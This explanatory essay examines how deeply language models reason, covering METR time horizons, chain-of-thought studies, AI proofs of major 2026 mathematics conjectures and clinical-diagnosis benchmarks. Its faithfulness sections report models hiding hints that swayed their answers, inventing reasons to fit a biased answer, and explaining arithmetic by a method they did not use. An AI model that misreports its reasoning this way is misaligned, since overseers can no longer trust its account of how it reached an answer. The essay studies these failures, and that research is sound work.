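The first three figures come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper. The fourth comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the original paper. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author warns against taking the figure literally. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) noted that its tasks were becoming too easy to measure the newest models well. METR has since built harder ones, and in November 2026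 it reported that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

An agent that could manage only a few dependent steps would be unlikely to finish work that takes a skilled programmer three days. But a long task can consist of many short pieces that depend little on one another. Agents can also run their code and read the error messages, which helps keep errors from compounding. The horizons are therefore strong evidence that models can sustain long work with such tools, but weaker evidence of how far they can reason without them.

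A success rate of one half is also low for most purposes. If the risk of a fatal error were the same in every hour of work, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete a one-hour task 97% of the time, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less. These figures are calculated from that assumption, not measured. METR doesn't report a horizon at 99%, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

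Software may be a favourable case as well. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that a program can't score, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, as Kambhampati's account would predict. A doctor or lawyer can't treat a time horizon as the length of case a model could handle.

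### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Writing more steps doesn't always help. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words. In one, a model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and must judge whether a new string follows them too. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would give 50%. On a smaller set of these problems, o1-preview got 57.7% right, while GPT-4o, answering directly, got 94.0%.

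Reasoning also made models worse at recognising faces and slower to learn labels that had exceptions. Its effects on the other three tasks were mixed. In one of them, people probably do worse because they can't hold many details in memory at once, which is less of a problem for a model. All of these models are now old, and o1-preview and GPT-4o differ in more than whether they reason. But the pattern fits the research on experts, much of whose skill is recognition that they can't put into words, so a longer chain of thought is a poor sign of depth on tasks like these.

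More surprisingly, written steps can also hurt in logic, where each step follows from the one before. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a set of 23 million logical statements, each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained some models to write the proof before giving a verdict and others to give only the verdict. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements that needed longer proofs.

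The models that wrote proofs usually did better than those that answered directly on families of statements that were varied but needed fairly short proofs. On families that needed long proofs but had little variety, the models that answered directly did better, by as much as 50 percentage points. The largest gap was on statements based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons).

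In many of the failures, the model kept writing and never reached a verdict. Models that wrote proofs tended to make fewer mistakes when they did finish. Tong and colleagues also analysed a one-layer model on a much simpler task. Making the model four times as wide let it learn chains four times as deep if it answered directly, but only twice as deep if it wrote out the steps. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary from the Kempner Institute at Harvard, where the researchers work, attributes this to long traces diluting the information that the answer depends on.

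The result may not carry over to the leading reasoning models. Tong and colleagues trained their models to copy fixed proofs, whereas reasoning models learn through reward which steps to write and when to stop. The direct answers also don't show that a model can take hundreds of dependent steps in one pass. A pigeonhole proof can be extremely long, but anyone who counts more pigeons than holes knows the verdict at once. In the researchers' version, each pigeon could enter only some of the holes, so counting would not always give the right verdict. But a model that relied on counting could still be right most of the time, and the main test scored only the verdict.

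## Whether the written reasoning does the work

A model's chain of thought could produce the answer or have no effect on it, whether it reads exactly like a person's reasoning or nothing like it. The form of a chain and its effect are therefore separate questions, though people often answer one with evidence about the other.

### How the chains compare with people thinking aloud

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, had GPT-4.1 mark where models' written reasoning used each of 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as checking a step, working backward from a goal and recognising what one doesn't know. They concluded that models rely on "shallow forward chaining", with less nesting and self-monitoring than people show.

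The people in the study were probably not experts, since Kargupta and colleagues don't describe them as specialists. The 54 human records came from 18 participants, who could search the web and take notes while they talked. The researchers offer these records as "qualitative reference points" rather than a benchmark. The models were not the strongest either. Most were open models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest was DeepSeek-R1. The researchers left out commercial reasoning models because their makers publish only summaries of the chains.

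The direct comparison with people used just 30 records that human annotators had marked. Clear signs of self-awareness appeared in 49% of the human records and 19% of the models', and clear signs of abstraction appeared in 54% and 36%, respectively. But the models worked backward from the goal more often than people did, which doesn't fit plain forward chaining. In the full set of about 170,000 chains, every model also went back over earlier steps in more than 80% of its chains. The annotators complained that the models did this poorly, rechecking the same claims and returning to paths they had already explored.

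One problem was to cover a chessboard with dominoes when two opposite corners are missing. A participant saw that the missing squares have the same colour, while every domino covers one square of each colour, and showed in 166 tokens that it can't be done. DeepSeek-R1 needed 7,632 tokens to reach the same conclusion. Its explanation was that the two colours balance but the sums of the row and column numbers don't. That is a contradiction, because a square's colour depends on whether its sum is odd or even.

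On an open-ended problem about reforming healthcare, the human participant's reasoning was longer than DeepSeek-R1's, at 2,071 tokens to 747. The participant looked up four types of healthcare system, ranked them on several goals and added up the ranks, then was surprised that paying doctors out of pocket had come first. The surprise shows self-monitoring, but a health economist would be unlikely to choose a system by adding up ranks. Experts might differ from these participants as much as the models did. For example, the specialist who diagnosed the feverish patient voiced almost none of the steps that the student spelled out.

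Kargupta and colleagues also tried to improve the models' reasoning by identifying the sequence of elements associated with success on each type of problem and describing it in the prompt. This raised the more capable models' accuracy on dilemmas by as much as 60% relative to their earlier scores. The smallest model lost about half its accuracy on average, and every model failed all the design problems when given this guidance. The capable models could evidently reason in more varied ways than they did by default. However, dilemmas have no answer key, so another model graded the responses against one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of the improvement may reflect closer resemblance to Claude's response.

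### Replacing the chain with something irrelevant

It is easier to test whether the chain produces the answer, because researchers can change the chain and see what happens. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this with mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They work with Kambhampati, who thinks that chains mainly help with approximate retrieval. They trained small models (about 380 million parameters each) from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For each maze, they ran A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded the squares it considered on the way to a solution. A program can check such a record line by line, which nobody can reliably do with the pages of English that a reasoning model writes.

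One model learned only from the mazes and their solutions. Another learned to write the search record before the solution. A third learned to do the same, but its training examples paired each maze with the search record from a different maze.

| Training examples | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, open cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct record, then solution | 79.9% | 0.0% |
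| Another maze's record, then solution | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The irrelevant records helped as much as the correct ones, so on this task a record doesn't have to be meaningful to be useful. But the researchers trained a separate model on the irrelevant records, and it could only succeed by ignoring their content. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model trained on correct records used their content. Quanta Magazine makes the experiment sound more conclusive than it is by describing it as replacing a model's correct records with irrelevant ones.

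Valmeekam and colleagues tested a similar model on mazes that required longer searches than any in its training. It solved 16% of the hardest ones, and only about half of those solutions came after a valid written record. But a single wrong line makes a record invalid, so some of the invalid records may still have been useful.

The results were broadly similar when the experiment was repeated with Qwen3 8B, an existing model about twenty times as large. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) also describes a question-answering experiment. Llama and Qwen models that were trained on wrong reasoning followed by right answers did better than models that were trained on correct reasoning.

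The benefit of written reasoning might come from the extra tokens themselves rather than their content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that a row of dots could replace a chain of thought on some tasks, but only if the models had the right training. When the training examples mixed dots with reasoning specific to each problem, the dots gave no benefit on the longer problems.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a similar effect in much larger models without special training. On questions that require recalling two facts and adding them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, presumably because a model reads from left to right and can't start working on a question before reaching it.

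These gains are much smaller than the accuracy that models lost in Greenblatt's test when filler replaced their chain of thought. Filler can't carry a result from one step to the next, so the content of a chain should matter most when a problem needs many dependent steps. The maze experiment suggests this isn't always true, since searching a maze seems to need many dependent steps.

### Altering one step at a time

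Researchers can also alter only part of a chain. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version of this test, in which researchers cut the chain off after each sentence and ask the model to answer immediately. If the answer stops changing before the chain ends, the remaining sentences did not affect it.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score individual steps. They slightly alter the numbers in a step, ask for the answer immediately and measure how much this changes the probability of the model's original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. If the two changes are Δ₁ and Δ₂, the step's score is

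(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|) / 2.

They call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning the probability moved by half a percentage point or less on average. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Larger models tended to write fewer decorative steps, but the problem was not limited to small models, since the eleven models in the study had up to 1.1 trillion parameters.

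The score probably counts some useful steps as decorative. Suppose a model needs ten steps to solve a problem and the researchers alter the second one. If they ask for the answer straight away, the model is unlikely to get it whether or not the step was altered, so the probability barely changes, even though the later steps depend on the second one. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, as one would expect if this happens often. They acknowledge that their method may miss some of the ways a step can matter.

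Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps left accuracy mostly intact, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This shows that a model can get the answer from a shortened chain, but not that it could have written the remaining steps without the deleted ones. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that it could. After training on 300 shortened chains, a smaller Nemotron model still got 88% of problems right while using an average of 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, so at least a third of its usual text was unnecessary.

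Some of the decorative steps were checks. In some cases, the researchers put errors into the earlier working and left a correct check after it, but the model ignored the check and gave the wrong answer. When they adjusted the model's internal activity while it read the check, it used the check and recovered the right answer in up to about half of these cases. Words like "let me verify" are therefore poor evidence that the model is checking its work, although it may be able to use a check it would otherwise ignore.

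### Whether such tests can be trusted

All of these experiments assume that a model treats an altered chain much as it treats its own. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt this. The researchers had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in writing, then changed a digit in one of the steps. For example, to add 435 to 111, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511 and then 511 + 30 = 541. If the model uses the 511, changing that number to 611 should make the next result 641.

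On average, the next result followed the altered number only 39% of the time. Even when the model just had to copy the finished sum, it ignored the altered version about half the time and gave the original answer, so it must already have worked out that answer in some other way.

The researchers then let the model continue writing after the change and examined 60 of the results by hand. In 73%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In another 23%, it reached the right answer by inventing a way around the error or ignoring its own working, which looks more like justification than reasoning. In 3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer.

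A model that can detect a planted error may stop relying on a step it would normally have used. Kang and colleagues tested this on one step by controlling the model's attention to earlier tokens. The model followed the altered number 21% of the time when its attention could shift freely, and 73% of the time when they forced it to use attention patterns from runs without any error.

People do much the same. An accountant who spots an impossible figure in her notes will recalculate it, but that doesn't mean she never uses her notes. Altering a step can therefore make a model seem to rely on its chain less than it normally does, and this may have affected Zhao and colleagues' scores as well. Forcing the attention pattern also interferes with the model, so the 73% doesn't measure normal behaviour either. Kang and colleagues conclude that it may be very hard in general to establish by experiment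 what causes what in an undisturbed model.

That doubt applies less to the maze experiment, in which nobody tampered with a finished chain. The study also covers only simple sums, which a model may be able to do without writing anything. Kang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that chains matter more on harder tasks. But outsiders can't run such tests on the strongest models, because the raw chains aren't public.

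### Influences that the chain leaves out

A chain of thought can also help produce an answer and still omit something that influenced it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers added hints to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When the models used a hint, Claude's chain mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's 39%. The researchers point out that the tasks didn't require a chain of thought, so the models might mention influences more often when they need to write out their reasoning.

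Anthropic says there is no specific reason why a chain of thought has to reflect how the model reached its answer. Pavel Izmailov of Anthropic and New York University told Quanta Magazine he doubts that training by reward encourages chains of thought to be faithful in this way.

Hints are artificial, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for the problem in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that make the same comparison in both directions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Exactly one question in each pair should get a yes. They asked 15 models each question ten times and looked for pairs where a model consistently gave the same answer to both questions.

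Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also usually answered "no" when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards "no" and then produced a reason to fit that answer.

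GPT-4o mini answered 13.5% of the pairs in this way, DeepSeek-R1 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.04% when it reasoned at length first. Claude's low figure is compatible with its failure to mention three quarters of the hints because the two tests measure different things. The hint test counts only cases where a known influence changed the answer, while the pair test counts every pair, including those where nothing pushed the model towards a wrong answer. A model can also pass the pair test by answering consistently, even if its written reasoning doesn't describe how it reached its answers.

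Another possible explanation for the contradictions is that changing the wording of a question changes which facts a model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain all of them. They found signs of the bias towards yes or no inside the models before any reasoning had begun, and in some cases a model kept the same facts for one version of a question and changed them for the other. They present this as only preliminary evidence that the answer came before the reasoning.

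### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can study a model's computation directly instead of relying on its written reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered without writing out its reasoning. Their method, which *Circuit Tracing* describes in more detail, replaces parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret and traces how these affect one another. The replacement only approximates the original model, so the researchers also tested their findings by changing activity inside the original.

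When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. A more direct association between Dallas and Austin was also active, so the model was using a two-step inference and a shortcut at the same time.

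When the model added 36 and 59, one part estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. The method was sound and general, and the model used the same machinery for addition in very different contexts. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as people learn at school, so its explanation was unfaithful to the method it had used.

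The diagnosis case is closer to what experts do. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in her upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to ask about. The model internally represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, without naming it, and suggested asking about vision problems. When the researchers suppressed that representation, it suggested a symptom of gallbladder trouble instead. Elstein's doctors also used an early hypothesis to decide what to ask next. A single textbook case can't show how often the model does this, or whether it would drop the hypothesis if later evidence contradicted it.

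These examples show that an unfaithful chain of thought, or none at all, doesn't prove that the computation was shallow. The model can take a few dependent steps internally and then describe them misleadingly, as people do when they misreport their reasons. Even if a model writes the chain after settling on its answer, the chain could correctly describe how the model reached it.

A faithful chain doesn't prove that the reasoning is deep, either. When o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis from Oliver's total, it wrote down the subtraction and gave the answer that followed from it. The chain may have been faithful, but the model was following a surface cue.

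Convincing reasoning that ends in a correct answer can also mislead. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes reached the right answer to a hard mathematics problem through a plainly illogical step, presented as if it were part of a proof. When shown that step separately, the same model classified it as illogical, so it could recognise the mistake but had not done so while solving the problem. Scoring only the final answer would miss this failure of self-checking.

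Readers who can't check an answer seem especially easy to mislead. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing people a model's reasoning chain, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept the answer, right or wrong. In another of their studies, DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering chains were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the hardest to follow.

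## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

Open problems in mathematics are the hardest test of the claim that models reason shallowly, because models have no solution to memorise and Lean can check every step of a proof. In 2026 models went from solving obscure open problems to solving some of the most famous ones.

### From obscure problems to famous ones

At the start of the year, people ran AI models on the roughly 1,100 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. By then, people had solved about 50 of them with AI's help. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, from early 2026, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that almost all of the 50 had received very little attention. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with another known result. For about a month, models solved some of the problems on their own. Then these solutions stopped,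 although Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem.

Tao put the success rate in systematic studies at 1% or 2% per problem. At that rate, attempting all of the 600 or so problems still open would produce six to twelve solutions, which would look impressive if only the successes were reported. In May, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*, reported nine more solutions from an agent that proposed proofs and checked each step in Lean.

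The First Proof challenge in February was a better test of research ability, because mathematicians chose ten questions that were unlikely to appear in training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, models solved more than half of them within a week, with varying amounts of human help.

The same article describes several collaborations in which people did much of the work. Ernest Ryu, an optimization researcher, used ChatGPT to prove that a method Yurii Nesterov published in 1983 always settles on the lowest value. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu picked out the correct parts and fed them back, and after about 12 hours he had a proof of a simplified version. In another project, mathematicians asked Google's AlphaEvolve for large values of a certain quantity, and it wrote a program to construct them. One of the mathematicians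 noticed that the program became much shorter when the number of items was a power of two, which led the group to a previously unknown structure of high-dimensional cubes.

The models needed less help as the year went on. In May, OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, in one attempt. According to the writer Benjamin Todd's October review of AI forecasts, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, by September. That month OpenAI also announced that an internal model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about the proof's origins, which OpenAI denied, so it is hard to say how much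 people contributed.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of the results came from a single prompt.

In late November both Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture is about the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix, defined as

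perm(*A*) = Σ_σ *a*_{1,σ(1)} *a*_{2,σ(2)} ⋯ *a*_{*n*,σ(*n*)},

where the sum covers every way σ of choosing one entry from each row and each column. The determinant is the same sum with half the terms subtracted instead of added. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but Valiant conjectured that no efficient series of additions and multiplications yields the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof puts the number of operations needed at no less than about

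exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *c*. Since *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), this eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. The best known method takes about 2^*n* operations, so the true minimum could be far higher.

People apparently did very little of this work. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an internal version of Claude discovered the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while the company's researchers helped improve the presentation.

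Publicly available models have also had such successes. Aaronson describes a new algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of its input to find a minimum spanning tree, the network of lowest total weight that connects a set of points. Researchers already had such a method that relied on random choices, but had sought one without them for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song say that GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas. They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

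### Breadth and depth

Tao told Patel that models "excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth", adding that he meant human experts. A model can try every standard technique on thousands of problems, which no person has the time or patience to do. But papers in the top journals usually start from a problem that existing methods can mostly solve and present a new technique for the remaining part. Tao had not seen models invent such techniques. AI had made his own papers "richer and broader", with more plots and more thorough literature searches, but he still worked on the hardest part of each problem with pen and paper.

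Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto draws a similar contrast between working horizontally through many problems and working vertically on one. He takes horizontal work seriously, and after First Proof he wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer".

Tao thought the models lacked depth because they could not build on partial progress. He compared them to machines that jump higher than any person but can't grab a handhold halfway up a cliff and continue from there. When two mathematicians work together, they adjust a failed idea until they have learned what works and what doesn't. In his view, the models mostly succeeded or failed outright, and retained nothing after the session ended.

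This was a reasonable description of the Erdős sweeps, but it fits later results less well. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. During the attempt, Claude raised the share of zeros proven to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, which is the kind of partial progress Tao had found missing. Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with Claude after months of joint work. A person and a model can evidently carry out the cumulative process Tao described, though Alpöge may have supplied much of the continuity.

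Tao also predicted that AI would solve some prestigious problems by luck, through a "backdoor" that everyone had missed, and that people who then tried it on their own problems would still see success rates of 1% or 2%. OpenAI's 372 results don't refute this by themselves, because we need to know how many problems the model attempted to calculate a success rate. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence against pure luck. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that people had named it for decades as the result to watch for, so it can't be an example they chose only after AI had found it easy.

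Since the autumn Tao has written more about what people will learn from AI proofs than about whether models can find them. Tao (2026) warned on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that an AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters don't need the answer, and the problem matters to mathematicians mainly for the ideas they would have to develop to solve it.

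In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof that the Euler equations for ideal fluids can break down. Three mathematicians had written it in readable form with heavy use of AI. Next was a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force on the fluid. Its strategy was clear, but it still needed to be written up properly. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only as computer code.

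So the contrast between broad models and deep people no longer holds for solving hard problems. People may still be the ones who turn the solutions into something others can use, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did with their algorithm.

### How deep the Riemann proof is

The Riemann hypothesis is a good case for examining depth because several experts have commented on its proof and Alpöge has described how he and Claude found it. One way to state the hypothesis uses a sum over the whole numbers up to *X*,

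ψ(*X*) = Σ Λ(*n*),

where Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and zero otherwise. On average ψ(*X*) is close to *X*. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the difference is never more than a constant times √*X* (log *X*)², which means that the primes stay very close to their expected pattern.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran it through several independent checking programs, two of which have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof.

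Much of a long proof consists of separate results that are combined only near the end, so it has fewer dependent steps than lines. Even so, a proof this large seems unlikely to be shallow in the sense of having few steps. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which studies deep connections between number theory and other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

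It is less clear how far Claude could have got without Lean. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, and any error ruined the proof, the chance of writing 17 million correct lines would be

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^17,000,000 ≈ 4 in 100 million.

No person or model is likely to be that reliable, so Lean must have caught many mistakes. The length of the proof is therefore evidence about Claude and Lean together. But Lean doesn't show which valid steps lead towards the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude and Alpöge had to find those themselves.

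Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives some idea of how they found it. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov for a simpler version of the problem, which involves counting the points on a curve over a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a function of degree *d* that has a zero at each of the *N* points, and made each zero repeat at least *m* times. A function of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so *Nm* ≤ *d*, and therefore

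*N* ≤ *d*/*m*.

The bound gets tighter the more often the zeros repeat. Repeated zeros are easy to recognise with derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so mathematicians had been unable to apply the argument to ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude instead used theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. They applied the lifts one after another, with each lift imitating a repetition. Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts for the sum up to *X*, which Alpöge says will astonish other mathematicians.

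Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a toy version of the problem, and that he guided Claude to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He mentions tens of surprises like the √*X* suggestion. This is strong testimony that Claude contributed new ideas, though Alpöge works for Anthropic, which made Claude, and other mathematicians have only begun to reconstruct the argument. Number theorists already knew both Stepanov's method and theta lifts, so the proof could also be an extraordinarily good combination of known tools.

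Specialists with no stake in the models have found new concepts in other proofs. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for many years. On first reading OpenAI's proof, she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction and unlike the codes researchers in her field had used. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thinks the work on VP ≠ VNP goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

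Those proofs also use old ideas, as human breakthroughs usually do. Aaronson's early impression is that both proofs of VP ≠ VNP compress something in a highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century method of constructing an object that differs from everything on a list. One can still call all of this approximate retrieval, but only if retrieval includes inventing the kind of tool that specialists in the field did not have.

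The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weakest as an explanation of why the result holds. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously, perhaps very soon, while Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, argues that proofs have only ever been a proxy for human understanding, and a poor one once machines can produce proofs without that understanding. He wants mathematicians to earn academic credit for a good "motivated explanation", as they do for proving something new.

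Someone can understand an argument and explain it badly, so an unreadable proof isn't evidence that the model has no grasp of why the result is true. Extending the method to new cases is a better test. Alpöge says the method easily extends to the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a large family of related functions, and he expects it to extend further. The proof therefore seems to rest on a general principle, but we don't yet know whether Claude could pick out that principle from the millions of lines of detail.

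### Fields without a checker

Models have been much less reliable at some of the parts of mathematics that no program can check. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, with citations that were often irrelevant and confusing. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof, so Lean's check of the code doesn't establish that the written proof is correct.

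This fits Kambhampati's prediction that models will improve fastest where training has a reliable check. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether it is clearly written. Models sometimes write well, though. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta that a proof from a Google system was "very elegant, correct, beautifully written". The proof dealt with a simple case, but it revealed a structure that helped Vakil and his colleagues see how the general argument should go. They then sketched the general proof, and the system filled in the details.

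Tao doubts that training by reward can teach a model to recognise which ideas will prove fruitful. Copernicus's Sun-centred theory predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. A training program that rewarded accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy. The better theory was accepted only after Kepler replaced circular orbits with ellipses, so the reward would have come decades too late. A doctor's judgment is usually easier to assess than a new planetary theory, but doctors may also wait years to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

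Some of models' mathematical ability doesn't depend on a formal checker, however. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Another expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had contacted him about problems that AI models had helped them find. The models were examining an ordinary written argument, much as a lawyer might check an opponent's brief for weak steps. People still had to decide whether the objections were sound, which is easier in mathematics than in law.

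Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would include much of programming and some of science, but only part of what a doctor or lawyer does. A model could reason correctly from a patient's chart and still reach the wrong diagnosis because nobody asked the patient about a recent trip abroad.

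## Models and physicians on clinical reasoning

Two studies from April 2026 seem to conflict on whether language models can reason like doctors. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions asking for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Later that month, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reported that OpenAI's o1 models outperformed physicians, even at listing possible diagnoses for real emergency patients. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what counted as a correct list.

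### Two ways to mark a differential diagnosis

Rao and colleagues took their cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. The model reads about a patient and names the conditions worth considering, then moves on to tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. A question can have several correct answers, and the model fails the question unless it gives all of them and nothing else.

This standard is hard to meet for a list. If a model must accept or reject eight conditions and judges each one correctly 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.82^8) and fail about 80% of such questions. Rao and colleagues' accuracy figures, which appear to give credit for partly correct answers, are consistent with this. The models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and their accuracy on differential diagnosis averaged about 21 percentage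 points lower than on final diagnosis.

In Brodeur and colleagues' emergency experiment, each doctor or model could name up to five conditions, and succeeded if one was exactly right or very close. If a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung, a list that includes the clot but leaves out a heart attack would succeed. Under Rao and colleagues' rules, the same list would fail if the answer key included both the clot and a heart attack.

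The two teams also set up their models differently. Rao and colleagues left reasoning settings off wherever they were optional. Brodeur and colleagues set reasoning effort to high, according to allenlimd's critique of their study in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. The 80% failure rate is therefore weak evidence about a model that can write out its reasoning.

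Rao and colleagues also combined each model's accuracy on five types of question into a single score. They plotted the five accuracies as the corners of a pentagon and divided its area by that of a perfect pentagon, which comes to

(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

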